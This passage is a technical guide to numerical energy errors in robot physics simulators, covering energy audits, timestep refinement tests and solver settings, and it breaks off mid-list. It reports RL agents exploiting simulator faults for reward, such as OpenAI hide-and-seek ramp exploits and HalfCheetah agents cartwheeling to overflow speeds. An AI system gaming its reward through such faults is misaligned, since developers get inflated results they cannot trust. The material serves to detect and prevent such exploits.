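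Some creatures moved so violently that the solver failed to converge. The integrator then computed wrong velocities, and the body parts flew apart. Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings for each creature and stopped the simulation when there were too many. They also checked for very high speeds and stopped simulating any creature that had exploded. The warnings are direct evidence of a numerical fault, but they don't show that the creatures benefited from it. Since most scoring rules rewarded movement, an explosion could have scored well if the simulation had continued.

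They also found weaknesses in the stability of other engines, and expected any evolutionary system of this kind to need similar checks. A shorter timestep would have made the simulation more stable, but a typical run already took four to eight hours.

### Ramps in hide-and-seek

In 2019, OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a MuJoCo environment with movable boxes and ramps. The agents developed strategies that the developers had not known were possible. In two exploits listed by Packt Hub, seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, and hiders removed ramps from the play area. Dharna and colleagues explain that the hiders did this by pushing a ramp into a corner at just the right angle until it passed through the wall.

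The ramp passed through the wall because the contact forces failed to keep them apart, but this doesn't show that the simulation gained energy. MuJoCo's contacts are soft, so a strong push can force bodies to overlap.

The seekers' launch would count as energy injection only if they rose higher than their speed and the forces on them could explain. A body running at 3 metres per second can rise about 46 centimetres on a frictionless ramp without gaining any energy from numerical error. The agents could also apply a force to themselves while off the ground, as they did when riding on boxes in the earlier example, and this force could have done extra work during the launch. The ramp launches are therefore anecdotal evidence that the agents exploited the physics, and weak evidence of a numerical error. The fix that Dharna and colleagues mention was for a different exploit, in which hiders ran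 away forever.

### The cartwheeling HalfCheetah

Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) confirm in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that some of their agents broke the MuJoCo simulator. They trained the agents on HalfCheetah, a standard task in which a simulated two-legged robot must run forwards as fast as possible. Their training method, PETS, fits neural networks to recorded motion and uses them to plan actions. An automatic search adjusted the settings for both training and planning.

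Some of the tuned agents learned to cartwheel instead of run. The five best agents from one search method averaged returns of about 50,000, while fast-running agents typically scored around 10,000. Each episode has 1,000 control steps and the reward is mainly forward speed, so these returns correspond to average speeds of roughly 50 and 10 metres per second.

In some runs, the simulated robot moved so fast that the simulator stopped with a numerical overflow. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) quotes a MuJoCo warning about an invalid or very large acceleration after 40.42 simulated seconds. The simulation can run for a long time before it fails, so a short test might have missed the problem.

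The overflow proves that the simulation failed numerically, but not that numerical errors produced the speed. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the simulator failed after cartwheels had built up the speed. Zhang and colleagues instead describe a bug that lets the forward speed grow to infinity. A cartwheel is physically possible, and the motors could have supplied much of the energy.

The speeds near the end make large integration errors likely. If the robot rolls at 50 metres per second on limbs that reach half a metre from its centre, it turns at 100 rad/s. With a 10-millisecond timestep, that is 57 degrees per step, which is too much for formulas that assume small rotations. An energy balance from the early cartwheels would help show whether false energy made them worthwhile.

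The agents learned to cartwheel in a way that resembles the damper search. They had to stumble and fall, which lowered their reward, before they could turn a fall into a fast roll. One version of the agents' search returned them to an earlier checkpoint whenever their performance dropped sharply. Those agents reliably learned to run fast but not to roll, because the search discarded the falls that came before rolling.

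A version without backtracking regularly replaced the worst agents with copies of the best, so an exploit found by one agent could spread through the population. Each copy normally included the recorded motion from which the original agent had learned. When the copies left out these recordings, performance on HalfCheetah fell by 25 per cent if the search tuned the planner and by 75 per cent if it tuned the model. This fits the idea that the learned model needs examples of the unusual motion, although recordings of ordinary running would also help.

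The failures also affect how to interpret the benchmark results. Zhang and colleagues report a tenfold improvement over hand-tuned settings on HalfCheetah, but the overflow occurred during the evaluations behind that figure. They stopped plotting a training curve once a third of the agents had failed and did not repair the simulation. Lambert and colleagues call for new simulators and tasks.

### Does jitter come from integration errors?

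*Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization* (Chandra, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) argues that trained policies often jitter because the neural network exploits the simulator's integration errors. Its method, PIPER, adds a penalty during training when an action and the predicted acceleration don't satisfy the equation of motion.

They tested PIPER on four robot-arm tasks in MuJoCo, with five training runs per algorithm, and measured the success rate, its spread, the final distance from the goal, and the steps needed to reach 95 per cent success. In a task where the arm pushes a block, the final distance from the goal fell from 12.4 to 8.1 millimetres and the spread from 14.3 to 7.7. They interpret the smaller spread as less "force jittering", but a policy can succeed consistently while its joints shake, so a smaller spread does not show that jittering fell.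 They did not measure vibration or the simulator's energy error, and they kept the timestep at 2 milliseconds.

PIPER also improves results where integration errors should matter least. In a reaching task without contacts, one algorithm's final error fell from 7.55 to 2.15 millimetres. For a mechanism like the mass on a rotating arm, turning at 2 rad/s with this timestep, the energy error is only about 0.005 per cent per step. The penalty may help for other reasons, for example by giving the training algorithm extra information about how the arm moves.

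This penalty can also miss false energy. PIPER trains its acceleration network on velocity changes recorded from the simulator. If the engine computes all forces at the start of a step, these changes exactly satisfy the equation of motion at that instant, even when the step is unstable.

If the equation includes the torque from the earlier damper with b = 5, a perfect acceleration network would give a penalty of zero, because inertia times acceleration equals the torque. At 1 rad/s, the torque is −5 N m and the acceleration is −500 rad/s². One time step still changes the velocity to −1.5 rad/s and raises the kinetic energy from 0.005 to 0.011 joules.

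For tasks with contacts, PIPER also checks the power balance, but in this example that check misses the energy gain too. At the start of the step, the damper removes energy at 5 watts, which would be 0.025 joules over 5 milliseconds. The calculation leaves out the term ½h²Ia², where a is the acceleration. This term adds 0.031 joules, so the system gains energy over the step instead of losing it.

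Some causes of jitter would remain even in a perfect simulator. A policy that reacts strongly to velocity can make a joint vibrate because it holds each torque for a whole control period, like the digital controller described earlier. Noise in the observations or actions can also cause jitter, as can a reward that doesn't penalize rapid changes in torque.

Integration errors could therefore plausibly cause jitter in some contacts and stiff joints, but these experiments do not establish that they do. A better test would be to train the same policy at several timesteps, with the same control period and reward, and compare the returns and the vibration. If a longer timestep gives higher returns together with unexplained energy, the policy is probably exploiting the error. A difference in returns alone would not show this, because the timestep also changes contact softness and numerical damping.

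Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael provide part of such a comparison for the Acrobot, but their timestep results concern energy drift rather than the returns of trained policies. They also found that adding a physics penalty to learned models of the Acrobot's motion made the models violate the physical constraints less, but did not make long predictions more accurate. A lower penalty value is therefore not enough to show that a policy has stopped using simulator errors.

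## How to tell numerical energy from real performance

A robot that runs faster than expected may have learned a better gait or may be gaining energy from numerical errors, and its return can be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an energy audit tracks the work done by every force in the simulation, and a refinement test reruns the same policy with smaller numerical errors.

### The energy audit

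The audit repeats five operations in every physics timestep:

1. Record the velocities v, the kinetic energy and the potential energy at the start.
2. Let the engine take the step, and record every force it applied, converted to forces at the joints: motors, dampers, springs, gravity, Coriolis and centrifugal terms, contacts and outside pushes.
3. Record the new velocities v′ and the new energies.
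4. Calculate the work of each force F as hFᵀ½(v + v′).
5. Add the result to a running total for that force, and compare it with the work that such a force could really do.

The average velocity in the fourth operation makes the accounts exact. If the inertia matrix M is constant and the engine computes forces at the start of the step, its update is M(v′ − v) = hΣF. Multiplying both sides by the average velocity gives

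½v′ᵀMv′ − ½vᵀMv = Σ hFᵀ½(v + v′).

The left side is the exact change in kinetic energy, however unrealistic the forces are. The two sides therefore stay equal even while a simulation is exploding, and false energy appears as work attributed to a force that could not have done it.

The unstable damper from earlier applies a torque of −5 N m, which changes the joint's velocity from 1 to −1.5 rad/s in one 5-millisecond timestep.

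- The kinetic energy rises from 0.005 to 0.01125 joules, a gain of 0.00625.
- The average velocity is −0.25 rad/s, so the damper's work is 0.005 × (−5) × (−0.25) = +0.00625 joules.

The power calculated from the average velocity therefore shows that the damper added the energy. The power calculated from the old velocity alone would show the damper braking, which is why PIPER's power check missed the gain.

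Positive work by a force that should only dissipate energy is the clearest sign of a numerical fault. Other forces have their own limits:

| Force | Work it can really do |
|---|---|
| Damper or joint friction | zero or negative |
| Spring or gravity | equal to the fall in its potential energy |
| Coriolis, centrifugal and gyroscopic terms | zero, once the change in M is included |
| Contact with a fixed surface | zero or negative in total since the contact began |
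| Motor | positive or negative, within its torque and speed limits |

The ball that landed on a very stiff spring illustrates the second row. In the first step the spring applied no force, so it did no work, yet its potential energy rose by 78 joules. In the second step it did 1,200 joules of work while its potential energy fell by only 78. The false energy is therefore 78 joules on entry and 1,122 on exit, which add up to the whole gain.

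Small energy discrepancies are normal. Under semi-implicit Euler, the error that gravity introduces into the energy balance is ½mgh times the change in vertical velocity, where h is the timestep. At a 5-millisecond timestep, a 10-kilogram robot that jumps at 3 metres per second appears to lose 1.5 of its 45 joules before it lands. This apparent loss cancels when the floor sends the robot upwards again, so the error does not build up over a regular gait.

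A damper can also show a little positive work when an impact reverses a joint's motion within one step, because its torque still opposes the old direction. A running total that keeps rising is much stronger evidence of numerical energy than one positive entry.

### Blind spots of the audit

The inertia matrix of a robot changes as its limbs move, and the exact formula then misses part of the energy. The missing part is

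½v′ᵀ(M′ − M)v′,

where M′ is the inertia matrix in the new pose. In the earlier example of a mass on a rotating arm, the first 10-millisecond step raised the energy from 50 to 51.5 joules. The centrifugal force did 0.5 joules of work, and the change in M added the other 1. An audit that leaves out this change would find only a third of the false energy.

For an implicit integrator, the energy audit needs the damping torque at the end of the step, because the integrator applies the damper's torque at the new velocity. The engine may instead report the torque at the old velocity. In the worked example, implicit damping slows the joint from 1 to 0.29 rad/s. Using the reported torque of −5 N m, the audit would show a loss of 0.016 joules, over three times the kinetic energy the joint started with. Using the end-of-step torque of −1.43 N m, it gives the correct loss of 0.0046 joules. RK4 evaluates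 the forces four times per step, so the audit won't balance exactly with any single set of recorded forces.

MuJoCo's energy total also omits the energy stored in soft contacts. According to its *XML Reference*, the total includes gravity, passive springs and the kinetic energy of the bodies, but no energy in constraints. It can therefore fall and rise again during a landing without any fault. For this reason, the table uses the total work a contact has done since it began. This stays at or below zero in an elastic bounce, but goes above zero at once in a launch from a starting overlap.

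Some forces in MuJoCo can legitimately do positive work. MuJoCo's passive forces include gravity compensation, which can lift a limb without a motor, and fluid drag, which can speed up a body in a wind. A moving surface can also do work through a contact. The audit needs separate entries for these, or it will count their work as false energy.

Mixing quantities from different time steps causes another error. After a full step, MuJoCo has updated the positions and velocities, but the other quantities still belong to the previous state. Users should read the forces first, then recompute the energies for the new state. MuJoCo also combines gravity with the Coriolis and centrifugal terms in one field, so users have to separate these terms.

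A simpler check isolates the integrator by starting the robot from a pose and speed that the policy actually reached, with the motors, dampers, joint friction, joint limits and contacts turned off. The energy should stay constant. According to the MuJoCo documentation, monitoring the energy of such a system is one of the best ways to assess the accuracy of a complex simulation. Robots with closed loops still need the joint constraints that close them, and MuJoCo does not count the energy of those constraints.

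### The refinement test

The refinement test keeps the policy, the reward and the control period fixed and shortens the timestep. With a 20-millisecond control period, the three runs could be:

| Timestep | Timesteps per action |
|---|---|
| 5 ms | 4 |
| 2.5 ms | 8 |
| 1.25 ms | 16 |

These runs need no further training. The shortest timestep takes about four times as much computation as the original.

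In most robot engines, ordinary integration error shrinks roughly in proportion to the timestep. Average returns of 520, 510 and 505 at successively halved timesteps would fit this pattern and point to a limit of about 500. Returns of 1,000, 510 and 505 would suggest that an effect present at 5 milliseconds disappears by 2.5 milliseconds. The unstable damper behaves like this because halving the timestep lowers hb/I from 2.5 to 1.25, and the joint starts to lose energy.

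The return is easier to interpret together with the audit:

| Return as the timestep shrinks | Unexplained energy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes little | small | the performance does not depend on the timestep |
| Falls sharply | large at first, then small | the policy used false energy |
| Falls sharply | small throughout | the policy had adapted to the coarse simulation |
| Stays high | large throughout | a fault in the model, or a force missing from the audit |
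| Rises | grows | a correction that becomes harder at short timesteps |

Baumgarte stabilisation with a fixed β can produce the last pattern because it pushes overlapping bodies apart faster at shorter timesteps. Shortening the timestep therefore does not always make the results more trustworthy.

A policy's return can fall at a shorter timestep even if the policy never exploited an integration error. With implicit damping, a joint with an inertia of 0.005 kg m² and a kd of 2 behaves as if its inertia were 0.015 kg m² at a 5-millisecond timestep. At 1.25 milliseconds, its effective inertia is 0.0075 kg m², so the same torque accelerates it twice as fast. A policy trained on the slower joint could overshoot and fall without having gained false energy. Training the policy briefly at the shorter timestep helps to separate the two explanations. If the return recovers and the audit still shows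 no false energy, the policy probably only needed to adapt.

Next, users can return to the original timestep and give the constraint solver more iterations. If the false energy disappears, an unfinished solve is the likely cause. Raising the iteration limit has no effect if the solver already stops before reaching it. MuJoCo's default limit is 100 iterations, but its Newton solver usually needs two or three, according to its documentation. When the solver stops before the limit, users can tighten its stopping tolerance instead. They can also turn off warm starting, which should not visibly change a converged solution.

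Changing the integrator at the original timestep narrows down the remaining causes. In MuJoCo, if switching from Euler to implicitfast reduces the false energy, the likely cause is damping in motors or tendons, fluid drag, or a fast-spinning free body. A further reduction with "implicit" suggests Coriolis forces in linked joints. If only the discrete integrator removes the false energy, stiff springs, position gains or contact springs are more likely. These results are only clues, because each integrator also changes the damping, and the discrete one changes how the solver treats contacts.

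### Mistakes that invalidate the comparison

Halving the timestep can change more than the numerical error. DART clears motor commands after every step by default. If a program sets a command only once per 20-millisecond control period, the motor is on for one step in four at a timestep of 5 milliseconds and one step in sixteen at 1.25 milliseconds. The robot would get weaker as the timestep shrinks. Motor delays counted in physics steps would also get shorter.

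MuJoCo's refsafe guard can also change the contacts. With the older integrators and the default time constant, a comparison that starts at a timestep of 16.7 milliseconds would have softer contacts at the start than at the end.

Simulators ignore some settings. mjlab's *FAQ & Troubleshooting* explains that mjlab ignores simulation options in a robot's own model file because it attaches the robot to a larger scene. Users have to set the options in the task configuration instead. mjlab now warns about this, but someone who missed the warning could change an option in the model file and unknowingly compare two identical simulations. Similarly, MuJoCo's two-part step function uses Euler even if the user has selected RK4.

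In Isaac Lab, the procedure depends on the engine. According to Isaac Lab's *Solver Comparison*, PhysX runs at the simulation timestep and has no external substep setting, so users shorten the timestep and raise the decimation to match. With MuJoCo Warp, they can increase the number of substeps instead. The sample configuration in Isaac Lab's *MJWarp Solver* uses one substep at 120 steps per second, so four substeps would run the physics at 480 steps per second.

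### Average returns, not single trajectories

Two correct simulations of the same robot soon diverge if their timesteps differ. MuJoCo's documentation notes that contacts strongly amplify small differences, in real physics as well as in simulators. If each foot strike multiplied a difference by ten, an error in the tenth decimal place would reach the units place after ten strikes. Comparing the robot's paths at two timestep sizes would therefore tell us little after the first few footsteps.

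Average returns over many episodes vary less than returns from single episodes. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 100 across episodes. With 1,024 episodes at each timestep size, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 4.4, so a difference of 5 could be chance, but 50 is too large to be. Every run should draw its starting states and random disturbances from the same distribution.

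Running the original settings twice also helps. According to mjlab, MuJoCo Warp does not guarantee identical results from identical inputs, even with a fixed random seed. The difference between the two runs shows how much results can vary when the settings stay the same. Checking the largest returns separately is also useful, because a launch in one episode out of a thousand may hardly change the average.

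Running the policy in another engine is a broader version of the test. Isaac Lab's *Newton Backend* reports transferring learned policies between Newton and PhysX in both directions, and running a Newton-trained policy on a real G1 humanoid. A successful transfer makes it less likely that the policy depends on the faults of one engine. A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the engines also differ in friction, contact softness and motor models.

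### Cheap warning signs

A full audit may be too slow for every training run, but several simple measurements can show where to look.

A force that overshoots in every timestep typically makes the joint vibrate at half the step rate, with its velocity changing sign at each step. Logging at the control rate can hide this vibration completely. With four timesteps per action, every logged velocity has the same sign, so the motion looks steady. Averaging the velocity over the four steps also hides the vibration, because the positive and negative values cancel. Counting sign changes at every physics step works better. Sign changes alone don't show that the solver is adding energy, though, because the vibration may be losing energy and a real digital controller can produce it too.

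Extreme joint speeds are easy to check against the motor's top speed, although a loose limb can briefly swing faster than its motor could drive it. Contact forces are harder to check because they can depend on the time step. If a hard floor stops a 1-kilogram foot moving at 3 metres per second in one step, the average force is 600 newtons with a 5-millisecond step and 2,400 newtons with a 1.25-millisecond step. The impulse is 3 newton-seconds in both cases, so it is a better quantity to monitor than the force.

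A few enormous returns among many ordinary ones may come from launches. In the earlier example, 999 episodes scored about 100 and one scored 10,000. The mean is then about 110 and the median is still about 100, so only the maximum would stand out. Rare successes in a difficult task can produce the same pattern. The motors' power limit helps to tell the two apart. If a 10-kilogram robot's motors deliver at most 500 watts in total, it cannot go from rest to more than 10 metres per second in one second on flat ground.

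Solver residuals measure how far the constraint forces are from a converged solution. MuJoCo's fwdinv check reports such a residual, but it doesn't measure integration error. The unstable damper has no constraints, so its residual would be nearly zero while its energy more than doubles at every step. Users who calculate accelerations from recorded velocities can also get a false alarm, because MuJoCo's implicit integrators change the relation between velocity and acceleration. The invdiscrete option corrects for this.

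An undefined number (NaN) proves that some calculation failed, but it can pass through many later calculations before the program stops. *Dealing with NaNs and infs*, from the reinforcement-learning library Stable-Baselines3, explains that Python raises an exception for division by zero but not for other invalid results. A rule that ends the episode when the robot's height falls below 0.3 metres never triggers if the height is undefined, because the comparison is false. In mjlab, the first visible error may be that the policy's output has an invalid standard deviation. The cause could be the physics, the reward code, the neural network or a bug in the engine.

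### MuJoCo's automatic reset

When a simulation diverges, MuJoCo resets it, often removing the invalid numbers before they reach the training program. The reset returns the joints and free bodies to the model's reference pose and sets the velocities, controls and simulated time to zero.

The reset can make a failed episode look normal. If the reference pose is upright, a robot that had fallen is standing again after the reset, and a program that checks only its height lets the episode continue. Each reset also clears the warning counters, so to get the total for a training run, a program has to read them after every step and keep its own count.

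A reward based on position change can also hide a simulation failure. Suppose a robot starts at position zero, and its reward in each 20-millisecond control period is the distance it moved divided by 0.02 seconds. An integration error throws it forwards at 20 metres per second for one second, giving a total reward of 1,000. The simulation then diverges, and the reset moves the robot 20 metres back to the start. The reward for that period is −1,000, so the return is zero and the failure is hard to see in the training curve.

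If the program clips negative rewards to zero, the robot keeps the 1,000 in reward and can repeat the flight. When a program places the robot 10 metres behind the reference position, a reset near the start of the episode adds about 500 by itself. A reward based on the engine's velocity would not count this jump.

Simulated time should increase by exactly one timestep per step, so checking it is a simple test. According to a copy of MuJoCo's changelog on Safety CLI, the Python function for running many simulations returns the full physics state, so users can detect divergence by inspecting the time. Users can also turn off the automatic reset with the autoreset flag. The invalid values then remain visible, but the training program has to exclude them from the policy update.

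### Tools in mjlab and Isaac Lab

mjlab has a debugging tool that saves the moments before a failure. According to mjlab's *NaN Guard*, it keeps the last 100 simulation states and checks positions, velocities, accelerations and sensor readings after each step. When it first finds an undefined or infinite value, it saves the model and the recent states of up to five affected robots, then stops recording. Users can replay the states in a viewer. At a 2-millisecond timestep, 100 states would cover 0.2 seconds.

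The guard is off by default, and it does not trigger on a launch in which all values stay finite. The saved states are enough to recalculate the kinetic and potential energy, but they don't include the motor commands, so a full audit of the failure needs a separate record of those commands.

A second mjlab feature ends the episode of any robot with undefined values, so that training can continue. mjlab calls this "a band-aid, not a cure". If grasping an object always produces undefined values, the robot never receives the reward for grasping and cannot learn the task. mjlab logs how often these terminations occur, and a rise during training would suggest that the policy is moving towards the unstable region.

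Other features provide parts of an energy audit. mjlab's changelog lists several additions in version 1.3.0, released in April 2026:

- Metrics can run at every physics step, although mjlab averages the results over each control period. A metric for vibration should therefore use squared velocities or sign changes.
- Users can read motor forces and outside forces as generalised forces, which the work calculation needs.
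- A recorder can save data just before a reset. Custom training loops can also turn off mjlab's own reset at the end of an episode and read the true final state.

The same release corrected an error in mjlab's penalty for electrical power. The old calculation used the force before the gearbox, so it was wrong for any gear ratio other than 1. With a ratio of 20, an energy audit with the same mistake would count only a twentieth of the motor's work and report the rest as false energy.

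Isaac Lab's Newton interface has a debug mode, which is off in the sample configuration. *isaaclab newton.physics* also describes a function that each solver can extend to log its own diagnostics. The Kamino solver needs an extra check at the start of an episode because it stores the position of every body separately, so custom reset code can leave the bodies inconsistent with the joint angles. False energy in the first few timesteps would more likely come from such a reset, or from an overlap in the starting position, than from anything the policy learned.

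An NVIDIA toolkit for molecular simulation includes a more direct tool, a monitor that warns or stops the program when total energy drifts beyond a threshold. It is meant for isolated systems, whose energy should stay constant. A robot's energy changes whenever a motor turns or a foot lands, so a similar monitor would have to subtract the work done by each force before applying its threshold.

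## Which settings remove the errors, and what they cost

Several settings can often stop the same energy gain, but they differ widely in how much computing time they add. Correcting a wrong mass adds none while the simulation runs, whereas halving the timestep roughly doubles the computing time of the physics throughout training.

### From symptom to setting

| Symptom | Likely cause | Setting to try first | Cost |
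|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers become huge within a few steps | wrong masses or inertias, or gains too high for the timestep | masses, armature, gains | none |
| A joint reverses direction in every timestep | explicit damping or motor gains | armature, then an implicit integrator | none or little |
| A loose object spins faster and faster | explicit gyroscopic term | implicitfast in MuJoCo, an implicit routine in Bullet | little |
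| A fast-swinging chain of links gains energy | explicit Coriolis forces | implicit or RK4 | a slower solve, or four force evaluations |
| The robot jumps at the start of an episode | overlap in the starting pose | starting height, then a speed cap | none |
| Feet rebound faster than they land | contact too stiff for the timestep | longer contact time constant | softer floor |
| Heavy parts sink into light ones, or stacks jitter | unfinished constraint solve | substeps, then iterations | more computation |

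DART recommends trying a shorter timestep first, and it is the quickest change to make. As a permanent repair, however, it is among the most expensive, so it makes sense to look for a cheaper one:

1. **Correct the masses and inertias.** A lower leg entered as 0.02 kilograms instead of 0.2 has a tenth of the right inertia, which makes the left-hand side of the stability condition ten times as large. Programs that randomise masses need a second check. MuJoCo uses a shortcut for bodies with a simple mass matrix, and since July 2026 users can turn it off when they change a model after compiling it, according to MuJoCo's changelog.
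2. **Add the armature that the real motor has.** An armature chosen only because it calms the simulation belongs at the end of the list.
3. **Limit the gains.** DART warns that many gains that are stable at 1,000 steps per second fail at 60. In the stability condition, that change makes the damping term 17 times as large and the stiffness term 278 times. If the real robot uses the same gains, lowering them only in simulation creates a new mismatch. DART suggests modelling a stiff joint with the engine's own joint spring and damper, which it handles implicitly.
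4. **Choose an integrator that treats the offending force implicitly.**
5. **Soften the constraints.** This includes removing overlaps from the starting pose, lengthening the contact time constant and capping the separation speed.
6. **Shorten the timestep or add substeps.**
7. **Add solver iterations.** They come last because substeps usually achieve more for the same computation.

Users should change one setting at a time and repeat the energy audit after each change, because two changes made together can hide each other's effects. For example, a shorter timestep can stabilize a motor but make a fixed Baumgarte correction more forceful.

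### Changing the timestep but not the control period

Halving the timestep means doubling the number of timesteps per action, as in the refinement test. This number is the decimation setting in Isaac Lab and the frame skip in Gymnasium.

Anything else that the program defines per timestep also needs adjusting:

- With the contact's spring and damper unchanged, an ERP of 0.2 at 5 milliseconds becomes 0.11 at 2.5 milliseconds, and CFM rises by 11 per cent.
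- A filter that moves a signal 20 per cent of the way to its target in each step needs 10.6 per cent when the steps are half as long.
- A random push drawn afresh in every step disturbs the robot about 29 per cent less after halving, because more of the pushes cancel. Drawing the push once per control period avoids this.

### MuJoCo's advice on integrators

MuJoCo calls the timestep perhaps the single most important parameter a user can adjust. Its manual gives no universal value, because the comfortable range depends on the model. On integrators it is more specific:

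| Integrator | When MuJoCo recommends it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | for compatibility with older models | explicit motor damping |
| implicitfast | for most models | explicit Coriolis forces in linked joints |
| implicit | for linked bodies that rotate fast | slower factorisation; can drain energy |
| discrete | when stiff springs, position servos or strong damping meet contacts | extra damping; still under development |
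| RK4 | for systems that conserve energy or nearly do | four force evaluations per step |

For a legged robot, this means starting with implicitfast and trying the discrete integrator if the audit identifies position gains or contact springs as the source of the error. The discrete integrator avoids a matrix factorisation that the other implicit methods need, because it solves the constraints and updates the velocity in one operation. It isn't faster in every model, since stiff tendons, actuators and deformable bodies add work inside the solver.

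### Names and defaults in the main engines

The same remedy has different names in different engines. The table lists ordinary defaults, which individual robot models and training tasks often replace.

| Engine | Timestep | Integrator | Constraint solver | Overlap correction | Separation-speed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 2 ms | Euler | Newton, at most 100 iterations | solref: 0.02 s, damping ratio 1 | none |
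| MuJoCo Warp | from the MuJoCo model | from the model | from the model | solref | none |
| PhysX in Isaac Lab | 16.7 ms | semi-implicit Euler with implicit joint drives | TGS; 4 position iterations and 1 velocity iteration | built into the solver | maximum depenetration velocity |
| Newton | set by the user; 8.3 ms in Isaac Lab's sample | depends on the chosen solver | MuJoCo Warp, Kamino and others | depends on the solver | depends on the solver |
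| Bullet, through PyBullet | 4.2 ms | semi-implicit Euler | PGS, 50 iterations | ERP; split impulse | none by default |
| Drake, discrete mode | 1 ms | semi-implicit Euler with implicit contact | SAP, run to a tolerance | compliant contact | none |
| DART | set with setTimeStep | semi-implicit Euler | velocity-level impulses | error reduction | depends on the constraint |

MuJoCo Warp was officially released in February 2026. Its users should check the options stored in the model, because a file written for an older version of MuJoCo keeps its old integrator setting.

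Drake runs in continuous mode when the timestep is zero and otherwise in discrete mode, which uses fixed steps. Drake's *Discrete Models for Simulation* recommends fixed steps for their speed and robustness, with SAP, a convex solver, as the first choice. Drake's 2024 configuration sets a default timestep of 1 millisecond. For continuous mode, Drake's *SimulatorConfig Struct Reference* (2024) lists a third-order Runge-Kutta rule with error control, an accuracy of 0.0001 and steps of at most 0.1 seconds.

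Upgrading the simulator can also change how a robot bounces. When Drake made SAP its default solver in 2024, it adopted a contact model with zero dissipation by default, so users who want an inelastic landing have to set the dissipation themselves. If a robot started bouncing after this upgrade, its contacts may be returning energy as the model specifies, without numerical errors adding any.

### The Gymnasium locomotion tasks

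Many published results in reinforcement learning come from a few MuJoCo tasks in the Gymnasium library. Their model files use quite different settings:

| Task | Timestep | Integrator | Frame skip | Control period | Force evaluations per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10 ms | Euler | 5 | 50 ms | 100 |
| Ant | 10 ms | RK4 | 5 | 50 ms | 400 |
| Swimmer | 10 ms | RK4 | 4 | 40 ms | 400 |
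| Humanoid | 3 ms | RK4 | 5 | 15 ms | about 1,330 |
| Hopper | 2 ms | RK4 | 4 | 8 ms | 2,000 |
| Walker2d | 2 ms | RK4 | 4 | 8 ms | 2,000 |

HalfCheetah evaluates its forces a twentieth as often as Hopper and is the only one of the six to use Euler integration. These coarse settings make it more plausible that numerical errors contributed to the cartwheels that Zhang and colleagues saw.

To test a HalfCheetah policy at half the timestep, users can set the timestep to 5 milliseconds and the frame skip to 10. Gymnasium uses the product of the two, which stays the same, to calculate forward speed, so the reward keeps its scale. Scores from the altered task are not comparable with published ones.

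### Repairing a robot with light legs

The following example shows how to repair a simulation in which a 10-kilogram four-legged robot shakes its legs and jumps at the start of each episode. The figures come from applying the earlier stability and contact formulas to a simplified leg, not from a recorded simulation.

Each leg has a 1-kilogram thigh and a 0.2-kilogram lower leg, both uniform rods 30 centimetres long. The hip and knee have kp = 100 N m/rad and kd = 2 N m s/rad. The training program computes the torques itself, so the engine treats them explicitly. The timestep is 5 milliseconds, with four timesteps per action. The setup contains three mistakes: the model file gives the lower leg a mass of 0.1 kilograms instead of 0.2, the motors have no armature, and the robot starts with its feet 5 centimetres inside the floor. Baumgarte stabilisation removes a fifth of the overlap per step,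 with no cap on the correction speed.

**The starting state.** With the trunk held still and the leg stretched out, the inertia matrix of the hip and knee is

M = [0.051, 0.0075; 0.0075, 0.003] kg m².

Its smaller eigenvalue is 0.00186. Both joints have the same gains, so the stability condition for the whole leg is

(h²kp + 2hkd)/0.00186 < 4.

The left-hand side is 12.1. A small vibration grows by a factor of 5.5 each timestep, or about 900 within one control period, until the torque limit limits its growth. At the same time, the floor pushes the robot upwards at 2 metres per second. If the legs hold the body rigidly, this adds 20 joules of kinetic energy and lifts the feet 16 centimetres off the floor.

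**Correcting the mass** raises the smaller eigenvalue to 0.00275 and lowers the left-hand side to 8.2, so the leg is still unstable. A check of the knee alone would have missed this, because the lower leg's inertia about the knee is 0.006 kg m², which gives 3.75, just below the limit. But the knee torque also swings the thigh the other way, and the leg's inertia in this combined motion is less than half that of the lower leg alone.

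Suppose the model now includes the armature, and each rotor has an inertia of 0.00001 kg m² behind a 20:1 gearbox. This adds 0.004 kg m² at the joint. The eigenvalue becomes 0.00675 and the left-hand side becomes 3.3. The vibration now shrinks by about a quarter per step.

If the starting height is corrected so that the feet rest on the surface, there is no overlap to remove and the robot stays on the ground. A cap of 1 metre per second is still a useful safeguard on rough terrain. With this cap, the feet would rise less than 3 centimetres if the same 5-centimetre overlap returned.

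**Implicit damping.** The leg is now stable, but only by a small margin. If randomisation during training reduced the armature by a third, the left-hand side would be 4.2 and the shaking would return. Moving the PD controller into the engine and using an integrator that treats motor damping implicitly removes that risk with almost no extra computation. However, the joint responds more slowly because its effective inertia is 2.5 times the correct value.

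**Halve the timestep.** At 2.5 milliseconds the effective inertia is 1.7 times the correct one. This doubles the number of physics steps.

| State of the model | Left-hand side of the stability condition | Vibration after 5 ms (start = 1) | Feet rise after a reset | Physics steps per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.1 | 5.5 | 16 cm | 4 |
| Correct mass | 8.2 | 3.3 | 16 cm | 4 |
| Plus armature | 3.3 | 0.77 | 16 cm | 4 |
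| Plus correct starting height | 3.3 | 0.77 | 0 | 4 |
| Plus implicit damping | 0.37, limit now 7.0 | 0.63 | 0 | 4 |
| Plus half the timestep | 0.09, limit now 5.5 | 0.68 | 0 | 8 |

With exact integration, the slowest part of the disturbance would shrink to 0.73 of its initial size in 5 milliseconds. The last step brings the simulation closer to that value but isn't needed to stop the launches. Whether it justifies doubling the physics computation depends on the purpose. The error in effective inertia matters for a policy that will run on hardware, but probably not for a quick test of a reward function. More solver iterations would not have changed any of these numbers, because none of the three mistakes came from the solver stopping before it converged.

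### Letting an error estimate choose the step

A fixed timestep has to be short enough for the hardest moment of a simulation, such as a collision, which makes it shorter than necessary for the rest. Error-controlled integration adjusts the timestep during the simulation. Engineering programs for vehicles and machines have used it for decades, but in robotics, contacts have usually forced it to take tiny steps. The older trade-off, according to Drake, is that fixed steps are often faster but can become unstable with stiff contacts or miss the moment when a surface begins to slip.

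Kurtz and Castro (2025), in *CENIC*, combine error control with a convex contact solver, for which a solution always exists and the solver can always find it. Each step works as follows:

1. The integrator computes a trial step of length h.
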